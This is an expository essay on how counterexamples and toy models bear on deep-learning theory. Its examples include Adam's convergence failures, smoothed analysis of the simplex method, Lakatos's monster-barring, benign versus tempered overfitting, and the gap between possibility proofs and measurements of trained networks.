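These models trained successfully anyway. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain how this is compatible with the theorem in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*. Reddi and colleagues fix the settings and then choose a problem on which Adam fails, whereas people who train networks start with a problem and tune the settings to it. In the 100-step example, raising β₂ to 0.9999 changes the movement per cycle from about +0.10 to about −0.08, and Adam finds the correct point. A longer cycle would make Adam fail at the new setting too, but when people tune β₂ to train a network, the problem stays the same.

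Write β for the pair of settings and f for the problem:

| Claim | With quantifiers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Some settings work for every problem | ∃β ∀f: Adam converges | Refuted by Reddi and colleagues for β₁ < √β₂ |
| Every problem has settings that work | ∀f ∃β: Adam converges | Proved by Zhang and colleagues, with qualifications |

Every lock can have a key even if no key opens every lock, so both theorems can be true.

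Zhang and colleagues fix a class of problems by specifying the number of batches, how quickly the gradients can change, and how large the gradients of single batches can be relative to the full gradient. They prove that Adam converges if β₁ < √β₂ and β₂ is above a threshold that depends on the class. In general, though, it converges only to a neighbourhood of the critical points, which is larger when the batches disagree more. It reaches the critical points if every batch's gradient vanishes wherever the full gradient does, which is plausible for a network large enough to fit all its training data. Even then, a critical point may be a saddle or a bad local minimum.

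Reddi and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They wrote that their results call for "problem-dependent" settings and that a large β₂ helps in practice, but objected that in a network this could mean tuning separate settings for every weight, which would defeat the purpose of an adaptive method. The later theorem answers this objection fairly well, since one value of β₂ serves all the weights.

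Adam with a small β₂ can diverge even when the problem is chosen before the settings. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a fixed class of problems, and they prove that the range of bad settings grows with the number of batches. They also ran Adam with 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Small values of both settings raised the training error on this real data too, but only to about 1.4 times its level with good settings. On a function they constructed to show the failure, the error was 70 times as high.

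Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, strengthen the negative theorem. They remove the condition β₁ < √β₂ and need only a three-step cycle with slopes 2 + δ, −1 and −1, where δ is a small positive number chosen after Adam's settings. Adam also fails if each step draws its slope at random instead of following a fixed order. The same kind of example works for AdamW, the variant used to train Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3.

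This makes the theorem harder to dismiss, but the failure is small in practice. With the default settings, Adam fails on the three-step cycle only when the large slope is between 2 and about 2.00005, and its average loss then exceeds the best possible by less than 0.00004 per step. With β₂ = 0.95, the upper limit rises to about 2.003. It remains true that for any settings there is a problem on which Adam fails, but this family gives very little reason to worry about the settings people use.

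### A slow algorithm that is usually fast

Computer scientists had a similar argument about the simplex method, which solves linear programs, the problems of finding the largest value of a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The inequalities enclose a shape with flat sides, and the simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner, improving the value each time, until no neighbouring corner is better. In practice the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

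In 1972, Klee and Minty constructed a slightly squashed cube on which the walk can be extremely long. In two dimensions, the problem is to maximise x₂ subject to

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and x₁/4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 − x₁/4.

The best corner, (0, 1), is next to the starting corner, (0, 0). But a method that always changes the lowest-numbered variable that gives an improvement visits (1, ¼) and then (1, ¾) before reaching (0, 1). Each further dimension repeats the pattern and doubles the number of corners. With 50 variables, this method takes about 10¹⁵ steps to reach a corner that is one step from the start.

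The cube refutes "the simplex method is always fast" for such a rule. To explain why the method is usually fast, researchers in the 1970s and 1980s proved that it needs few steps on average for several distributions of random problems. These theorems specify a distribution P, but it may be the wrong one. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, quote the mathematician Alan Edelman's warning against confusing a random matrix with a "typical" one. Real linear programs have a lot of structure, so a theorem about random ones might not apply to any problem that people want to solve.

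Spielman and Teng instead let an opponent choose the problem and then add a little noise. If T(x) is the number of steps on input x, g is Gaussian noise scaled to the size of x, and σ is the noise level, the three approaches measure different things:

| Analysis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Worst case | the maximum of T(x) over all x |
| Average case | the average of T(x) for x drawn from P |
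| Smoothed | the maximum over all x of the average of T(x + σg) |

They proved that for one version of the simplex method, the smoothed number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/σ. Slow problems may exist anywhere, but they cannot fill even a small neighbourhood. This result is much more informative than an average over all problems because it also covers the neighbourhoods of structured problems. It requires only an assumption about noise, not a definition of which problems are typical.

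Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, argue that Spielman and Teng's assumption about noise is unrealistic. In most practical linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients are nonzero. Gaussian noise makes every coefficient nonzero, so problems with many zeros have probability zero under Spielman and Teng's model. Spielman and Teng had recognised this weakness and suggested adding noise only to the nonzero coefficients. But the squashed cube keeps its long path under small noise of this kind, because its proof works for any values between 0 and ½ in place of each ¼, even unequal ones. This is consistent with the smoothed theorem, since the long path belongs to Bland's rule for choosing the next corner and the theorem covers a different rule. Whether the cube is an isolated exception therefore depends on the kind of noise.

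Bach and colleagues add that the model's prediction is misleading. In smoothed analysis, more noise gives a better guarantee, but rounding coefficients tends to make linear programming software perform worse, so the manuals advise users to enter them as precisely as possible. In one standard test problem, random changes of 0.1% to some coefficients made the original solution violate a constraint by 150% on average. The coefficients evidently depended on each other, although they had looked like noisy measurements.

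They instead draw their assumptions from textbooks, source code, manuals and interviews with developers, and then prove a bound. Under assumptions of this kind, including the numerical tolerances that real software uses, they prove that a simplex method takes polynomial time on average. Some of these assumptions concern the algorithm itself, because the software people run differs from the textbook version. That difference may partly explain why the textbook version is slower.

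### Excluding awkward cases

Mathematicians also restrict claims after meeting counterexamples. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) follows an imaginary class discussing Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a solid with flat faces. A cube satisfies it, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has twice as many of each, so V − E + F = 4.

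One response is to declare that the hollow cube was never a proper polyhedron, which Lakatos calls *monster-barring*. Another, *exception-barring*, keeps the definition but excludes awkward cases from the claim, either one at a time or by restricting the claim to a class that seems safe, such as convex solids. Lakatos prefers a third, *lemma-incorporation*, which looks for the step of the proof that fails and makes it a condition of the theorem. The proof in the dialogue begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This is impossible for the hollow cube because its surface is in two separate pieces. Requiring that the surface can be stretched flat in this way excludes the hollow cube and also explains why it violates the formula.

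Lakatos also distinguishes *global* counterexamples, which contradict the conjecture, from *local* ones, which contradict a step of the proof. The philosopher Gregory Currie explains that if a counterexample is local but not global, the proof needs a new step, but the conjecture may still be true. If a counterexample is global but contradicts none of the stated steps, the proof relied on a hidden assumption.

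Adam's original proof of convergence assumed that √v_t/α_t never decreases. When the slopes cycle through 3, −1 and −1, it decreases after every large slope, and Adam goes to the wrong point. The example is therefore both a local counterexample, which refutes a step in the proof, and a global one, which refutes the theorem. Reddi and colleagues responded with a modified algorithm, AMSGrad, which makes the assumption true by dividing by the square root of the largest v so far.

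Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, then found another mistake in AMSGrad's convergence proof, which treated settings that may change between steps as if they were equal. They gave a counterexample to that step of the proof and repaired the theorem with a new proof of convergence. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives a simple nonconvex problem on which AMSGrad can converge to a local maximum. This contradicts the belief that AMSGrad is safe for training networks, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to convex losses.

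### Is "natural data" a repair or an evasion?

In deep learning, monster-barring means dismissing a counterexample because its data isn't natural. Reversed noise vectors and slopes of 100 every 100 steps may well be unnatural. But if "natural" just means "data on which the method works", no result could count against the claim.

One test is whether the defender specified P before seeing which cases fail. Bach and colleagues make this a rule for their own work. They consider it a mistake to prove a bound in terms of convenient quantities and then look for reasons why those quantities should be small in practice. The rule is strict, since mathematicians often discover the right condition by noticing which cases break a proof, as the class does with Euler's formula. A condition found that way can still be good, but it needs testing on cases that weren't used to find it.

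Nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of natural images. Simon and colleagues say that data distributions "have defied simple characterization". Demanding a formula would be unreasonable, and a claim is testable without one if it names a dataset, an architecture, a training method and a distribution of starting weights. For example, the claim that "networks of this kind, trained from the default random start on CIFAR-10, reach a training loss below 0.01 at least 99% of the time" can be tested and found false. Extending it to photographs in general is an ordinary inductive step, which may go wrong but is explicit rather than hidden in the word "natural".

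A restriction should also predict something new. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues predicts that, with a fixed dataset, smaller batches should require a larger β₂, because the threshold for β₂ rises with the number of batches. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the same work, cites studies of language-model training that report better results from tuning β₂ this way. The claim "Adam works on natural problems" would have fitted the opposite result equally well. However, applying the theorem to a particular language model would require estimates of the constants that define the problem class. Without them, we can't tell whether a β₂ of 0.95 is above the threshold.

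The third thing to ask for is a measured frequency. If 1,000 independent cases drawn from P contain no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in 1,000 cases more than 95% of the time. Unlike successes chosen by the method's inventors, this is evidence for a typical-case claim, but only for cases drawn from P. For example, on the same photographs, Goldblum and colleagues' networks trained well from the default initialization but got stuck when the initial biases were very large.

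Exact conditions are even better, when someone can find them. Heilman and Mohanty report a theorem that, for a class of simple convex problems with random data, Adam converges to the true minimum if and only if the data distribution is symmetric. This replaces the vague word "natural" with a definite condition. It is also a problem for Adam's defenders, since there is no general reason to expect real data to be exactly symmetric.

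### What the counterexample still does

A single counterexample that makes up little of the typical case can't refute a claim about typical cases, but it can refute an argument for one. Suppose someone argues that Adam will converge on ordinary data because the loss is convex, the gradients are bounded and the step sizes shrink at the right rate. The three-slope example has all these properties and Adam still fails to converge on it, so the argument is invalid even if its conclusion is true. The same reasoning applies to two other kinds of argument when they use nothing about real data. One infers good generalization from a two-sided uniform convergence bound, but such bounds are nearly vacuous for Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier, which generalizes well. The other infers bad generalization from the curvature of the loss, but Dinh and colleagues can change the curvature at will without changing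 the function the network computes.

A correct argument must therefore use some property of P that the counterexample lacks. This is useful to know even before anyone has found the property. For Adam, it turned out to be a relation between β₂ and the variation among batches. Likewise, because ReLU networks can have spurious minima, an explanation of successful training needs some further property, such as width.

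A counterexample may also show researchers what to look for in a trained model. Adam goes wrong in this one because a rare, large and informative gradient raises v when it arrives, and its effect on v then fades. Reddi and colleagues connect this with reports that such methods fail to converge in some applications, such as networks with very many possible outputs. They say their example is carefully constructed, but that it is "not unrealistic" to imagine the same problem slowing training down. Researchers could test this by recording the gradients while a real model trains, seeing how often large ones occur and checking whether Adam gives them too little weight. Finding rare large gradients would not be enough, because Adam may handle them well with a high β₂.

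Not every counterexample has this value. In the three-step cycle with a slope of 2.00005, the positive and negative slopes almost cancel, and Adam moves in the wrong direction. The example proves a theorem about all settings, but it would be strange to look for such a close cancellation in a language model.

### Rare failures

Simon and colleagues hope for a theory of deep learning that would predict average behaviour accurately instead of proving worst-case bounds, and they expect it to break down in "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". They accept these exceptions in exchange for a simple picture that is right in the cases people care about. Physicists do the same when they describe a gas by its pressure and temperature and ignore arrangements of molecules that are possible but extremely unlikely. This seems a sensible policy for a science of training, particularly as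 Simon and colleagues also want the theory's limits to be stated explicitly.

They also hope the theory will give AI safety work rigorous foundations. The policy is harder to defend there, because the rare failures may be the ones that matter. A model that fails on one request in a million behaves correctly in nearly every case, but if people send it a billion requests a day, it fails a thousand times a day. Failures also differ in how much harm they do. If 1% of answers contain a minor mistake and one in a million causes ten million times as much harm as a minor mistake, the rare failures account for 99.9% of the expected harm.

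P can also change after someone has measured it. An attacker searches for inputs that cause trouble, so an input that had almost no probability during testing may later turn up every day. Calling a counterexample "handcrafted" therefore doesn't show that it will stay rare, because attackers can handcraft inputs too.

Not every constructed failure is important. Some require weights that training never reaches, or inputs that no attacker could supply, and a safety argument still has to establish that the failure can occur in the system in question. But the frequencies that support typical-case claims are very hard to measure when failures are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent trials with no failures, and the result holds only while the inputs keep coming from the same distribution. A handcrafted case can at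 least suggest which inputs to try first.

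## Why possibility results cost less than claims about trained models

One example is enough to show that a failure can happen, but showing that it is rare takes a great many trials. Claims about mechanisms differ in cost in a similar way. Let Y be a behaviour, such as neurons responding to several unrelated things, and let M be a mechanism that might produce it, such as superposition. "M can produce Y" is usually much cheaper to establish than "this trained model does Y through M", for four reasons:

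1. The claim about the trained model entails the possibility claim, so it can never be the more probable of the two.
2. To prove a possibility, a researcher can choose the witness.
3. The researcher does not have to exclude other mechanisms that also produce Y.
4. The researcher does not have to measure anything in the trained model.

### What the entailment guarantees

Whatever a model does, it can do. If claim A entails claim B, then for any evidence E,

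P(A | E) ≤ P(B | E).

Suppose a researcher is 95% confident that superposition can make neurons polysemantic, and thinks that if it can, there is a 30% chance that it does so in a particular layer of a language model. Her confidence in the claim about that layer should then be 0.95 × 0.30, or about 29%. New evidence may change both confidence levels, but she should never be more confident in the claim about the layer than in the possibility. Any experiment that establishes the claim about the layer also establishes the possibility, so the easiest way to prove the possibility takes no more work than that experiment.

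Showing that something happens also shows that it can happen, but only in the same setting, and a toy model's setting nearly always differs from the trained model's. If a language model stores features in superposition, then some network can, but it doesn't follow that a network with two inputs and one hidden unit can. Proving a theorem about a toy model may therefore be harder than measuring a trained one.

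### Choosing the data: benign overfitting

Deep networks can fit photographs perfectly even when many of the labels are wrong, and still classify new photographs fairly well. This was a surprise, because textbooks often use a perfect fit to noisy data to illustrate overfitting. Bartlett, Long and colleagues looked for the same phenomenon in a much simpler setting in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019). Overfitting is benign if the learned function matches every training target, noise included, and still predicts new cases almost as well as the best possible function.

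With more coefficients than training examples, many linear functions fit the data exactly. Bartlett and colleagues study the minimum-norm solution, whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. A modeller can choose data for which this solution overfits benignly. Take 1,000 training examples with the target

y = θx₁ + noise,

where x₁ has variance 1 and the noise has variance σ². Add 100,000 irrelevant inputs, each with variance 0.0001, and let all the inputs be independent and Gaussian. The squares of one example's irrelevant inputs then add up to about 10.

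The minimum-norm solution gets the coefficient of x₁ nearly right (about 1% too small) and uses the other coefficients to memorise the noise. For each training example, it adds roughly that example's noise times its irrelevant inputs, divided by 10. On the same example, the squares add up to 10 and the full noise comes back. A new example has different irrelevant inputs, almost perpendicular to all the stored ones, so the memorised noise mostly cancels. What remains adds a squared error of about

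σ² × 1,000/100,000,

or 1% of the noise variance. With only 2,000 irrelevant inputs and the same total variance, it would add about σ², as much as the noise itself.

For other data, Bartlett and colleagues split the inputs into uncorrelated directions with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. They prove that with n training examples, the noise adds a squared error of

σ²(k/n + n/R), where R = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ²,

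up to a constant factor. Here k is the number of directions that vary too much to hide noise in, and R is the effective number of directions that are left. In the example, k is 1 and R is 100,000. The theorem bounds the error from below as well as from above, so overfitting is benign only if k is much smaller than n and R is much larger.

None of this required looking at a neural network. A theorist can choose another set of variances if the first one fails, but someone studying a network trained on photographs can't change the photographs.

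Some possibility results still take a lot of work to prove. The proof of this one needs many lemmas about the eigenvalues of random matrices. But most of that work went into finding a condition that covers every set of variances, and a single example would have taken much less. The possibility itself had also been shown earlier, for a different method. In 1998, Devroye, Györfi and Krzyżak studied a method that averages the training targets, with weights that grow without limit as the distance to a training input shrinks. It reproduces every training target exactly, and its predictions still approach the best possible with enough data. It took another two decades to prove the same for a method as common as linear regression.

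### When a possibility is informative

We may learn very little from a possibility result that is easy to obtain. A wide enough network can approximate any continuous function, so we often know in advance that some network shows a given behaviour. In information theory, learning that a claim is true provides −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability we gave it beforehand. That is about 0.001 bits for a claim we already thought 99.9% likely, and 3.3 bits for one we thought 10% likely. A possibility result is therefore most informative when knowledgeable people had doubted it.

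A possibility result is also more informative if ordinary training produces the example, since few people doubt that contrived weights can do strange things. A proof with few assumptions is better still, because each assumption might not hold in a real case.

Benign overfitting in linear regression contradicted what textbooks suggested, and gradient descent can produce it, because it reaches the minimum-norm solution when all the coefficients start at zero. The main weakness of Bartlett and colleagues' result is its assumptions about the data, which must be a linear transformation of independent random variables without heavy tails. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that whether benign overfitting occurs at all can depend heavily on whether the data are Gaussian, even for a method as well studied as minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

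The variances matter too. Suppose that the data have infinitely many directions, with fixed variances

λₖ = 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)).

As the number of examples grows, overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. It is not benign if the variances fall like 1/k^1.01, for example. Overfitting is benign for many more patterns of variance if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, and Bartlett and colleagues regard this as the more typical case.

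### Excluding other mechanisms

In *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*, Verreault-Julien uses a medical example to show what it takes to move from a possible cause to an actual one. In early 2021, some people developed unusual blood clots after receiving AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Scientists could not rule out the vaccine as the cause. If it was, the problem might lie in the modified virus that carries the vaccine's genetic material, in an additive, or in the production process. A specialist could list these possibilities quickly, but it took more data to implicate the vaccine, and modelling and experiments to identify the carrier virus as the likely cause.

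Simon and colleagues see complexity, not opacity, as the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning. They write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", since researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient. Researchers can also repeat a training run with one thing changed. This access makes claims about trained models much easier to establish than claims about patients or cities, but several explanations may still fit the evidence.

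Méloux, Portet and colleagues demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) with a network they trained to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could list every candidate explanation of the kinds they considered. They tried two common strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits that gave the right answers by themselves, then interpreted the units as logic gates. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for units that matched its intermediate steps.

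The hand-written XOR network shows how researchers test such a match. Its first hidden unit outputs 0 for (0,0), 1 for (0,1) and (1,0), and 2 for (1,1). Two readings of this unit fit all four inputs. If we count every output above 0 as "true", the unit computes OR. If we count only an output of 1 as "true", it computes XOR by itself, and the second hidden unit seems unnecessary.

To decide between the XOR and OR readings, we can run the network on (1,1) while replacing the first unit's output of 2 with 1, its output on (0,1). If this unit alone determined the answer, the network would now output 1. It outputs 1 − 2 = −1, which rules out the XOR reading. Under the OR reading, the answer should still be "false", because the second unit still detects that both inputs are on. The output of −1 fits this, provided that we count any output below ½ as "false".

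Intervention tests supported more than one explanation of the trained network. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, and both passed every intervention, each at several places in the network. They also found many circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and several valid sets of logic gates for each circuit.

Having several incompatible explanations may sometimes be harmless. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible even if they differ only in which units run the same algorithm, but both could be right, because a network may contain two working copies of it. Explanations that propose different algorithms are a more serious problem, because they imply different intermediate steps. One response that Méloux and colleagues discuss is to stop expecting a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. Another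 response is to adopt stricter tests.

Their finding is a possibility result from a toy model, so it doesn't show how many explanations typically fit a language model. A larger network has more places where an algorithm might seem to fit, but a richer task also gives researchers more ways to catch a wrong explanation. *Which Circuit is it?*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, studies similar questions in networks so small that researchers can sometimes list every subcircuit. But researchers don't have to choose between the explanations to know whether a network of this size can compute XOR.

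### Link uncertainty

A possibility proof also leaves out evidence about the trained model itself. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan defines link uncertainty as a lack of scientific and empirical evidence for the link between a model and the phenomenon it is meant to explain. She writes about neural networks that scientists use as models of something else, such as disease. She argues that link uncertainty, rather than our inability to follow the network's calculations, mainly limits our understanding of the disease.

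Sullivan compares two medical networks that are equally hard to follow. One classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link between the network and the disease is fairly strong. The other, Deep Patient, learned to predict 78 medical conditions from the records of about 700,000 patients. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups. She concludes that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, which makes it a poor guide to why people become ill.

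In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan treats scientific uses of neural networks as highly idealised toy models, and says that toy models provide only how-possibly explanations while their link to the target phenomenon is in doubt. The same reasoning applies when the toy is a small network and the phenomenon is the behaviour of a large one. Researchers then need evidence about whether the large network shows the behaviour and, if so, whether the toy's mechanism is responsible. Evidence for the behaviour alone does not reduce the uncertainty about the mechanism.

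Sullivan leaves open whether explanations of mathematical dependences need some other kind of link. Toy models of networks are a good case for this question, because a trained network is itself a mathematical object and a proof can sometimes supply part of the link. Very wide networks can train lazily, staying close to a linear function of their weights, so theorems about linear regression might apply to them. Bartlett and colleagues considered this route, but their theorem assumes independent components, and the features of such a network violate that assumption. They left the extension to deep networks open.

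### What it took to measure real networks

In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) trained networks on noisy data to see what kind of overfitting resulted. They classify a learning method by its error on new data as the number of training examples grows without limit while the labels stay noisy. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best possible, catastrophic if a classifier ends up no better than random guessing, and tempered if the error settles in between.

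Copying the label of the nearest training example is a tempered method. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, about 10% of the copied labels will be wrong too, however many examples there are.

In one experiment, Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a large image classifier, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They flipped some of the training labels, trained until the network fitted every label, and measured its error on new images with correct labels. They repeated this with different amounts of noise and numbers of training images. With more images, the error settled above zero, at a level that depended on the noise. Across their classification experiments, the error seemed to approach the share of flipped labels, much as it does for the nearest-neighbour rule.

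They also checked that fitting the noise caused the damage. On photographs of house numbers, networks whose training was stopped early came close to benign behaviour, while the same kind of network trained to a perfect fit was tempered.

| | Bartlett and colleagues | Mallinar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Linear regression can overfit benignly | Several ordinary networks show tempered overfitting |
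| Data | Any distribution that meets the assumptions | Standard image collections and some artificial data |
| Noise | A variance in a formula | Flipped labels, at several rates |
| More examples | A limit in a proof | New training runs at each size, then extrapolation |
| Alternative explanations | None to exclude | Compared early stopping with a perfect fit |
| Left open | Deep networks | Larger datasets and models; other tasks |

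The two results are compatible, because Bartlett and colleagues mostly consider data with many more dimensions than examples, whereas Mallinar and colleagues keep the task fixed and add examples. If the regression problem above had 50,000 training examples instead of 1,000, with the same 100,000 irrelevant inputs, the memorised noise would add about σ² to the squared error instead of 1% of σ². Mallinar and colleagues consider the fixed task more realistic. That seems right for a growing collection of photographs, although any real collection is finite.

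The linear theorem explains how a perfect fit to noise could do almost no harm, but the measurements showed that it does moderate harm in these networks. That is now what needs explaining, and even a very good how-possibly explanation has limited use for a network that doesn't show the behavior it explains. All this work established only how the networks behave, not the mechanism behind their behavior.

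Mallinar and colleagues looked for a possible mechanism in a toy model of their own, kernel regression, which describes infinitely wide networks in lazy training. It amounts to linear regression on a fixed set of features. If the variance of the kth feature falls like 1/k^α with α above 1, the squared error on noisy targets approaches ασ², whereas the best possible error is the noise variance σ². For ReLU networks with inputs on a d-dimensional surface, α is (d + 1)/d, so the excess error is σ²/d, which falls from σ² in one dimension to σ²/10 in ten. The derivation uses non-rigorous approximations, but simulations agree with it closely.

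This analysis left open whether a standard kernel can fit noise exactly and still be benign in a fixed dimension. Mallinar and colleagues knew of no such kernel and suggested finding one as future work. They had measured real networks but couldn't answer this possibility question. This doesn't contradict the entailment, because their finding about image classifiers doesn't imply that such a kernel exists.

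### The check on real models

Neel Nanda, who worked out how a small transformer performs modular addition, complained in an interview that many researchers never test their hypotheses by measurement. In his experience, people who come to AI alignment through theoretical arguments tend to play with toy models and form elegant hypotheses about real ones. Some write detailed research proposals with no step for checking the language models they care about, which he considers a crucial mistake. He has used toy models to good effect himself and objects only to the missing step. Part of the temptation to skip it may be that toy results take less work than claims about trained models and can look finished long before anyone has tested them.

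Liu defends toy models by pointing to physics. The Ising model represents a magnetic material as atoms that interact only with their neighbours. It still reproduces the sudden loss of magnetism above a critical temperature, and for some materials it predicts that temperature. This is a good defence of toy models that researchers then compare with measurements.

Researchers who follow Liu's advice to move between the toy and the real model one feature at a time also make the check as they go. In one project he supervised, a complex model behaved strangely on real data. A student built a simple dataset to reproduce the behaviour, but the model behaved differently on it, and making the dataset more realistic did not help. They eventually noticed that they could simplify the real data by adjusting a parameter, so they could start from the real case instead. If they had not compared the model's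 behaviour on the two datasets, the student might have spent months explaining the wrong behaviour.

Simon and colleagues value solvable toy models because they reveal mechanisms to look for in realistic networks. Deep linear networks, for example, learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Suppose that a pattern of strength s is learned by two weights a and b, which start out equal, with loss ½(s − ab)². Under gradient flow, the product u = ab grows at the rate

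du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Starting from u = 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 takes about 7.5 times as long to become half-learned as a pattern of strength 10. Researchers have since found that nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of such simplifications, such as the fact that linearised networks don't learn features.

Nanda's complaint is compatible with these defences, because Liu and Simon and colleagues also expect someone to look at the real network. The people who propose an explanation don't have to be the ones who check it there. Verreault-Julien suggests that a possible explanation can be worth pursuing before there is much evidence for it, and a theorist can help by identifying what others would need to check. Bartlett and colleagues did this when they wrote that their results did not directly apply to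 deep networks, and three years later a different group trained the networks.
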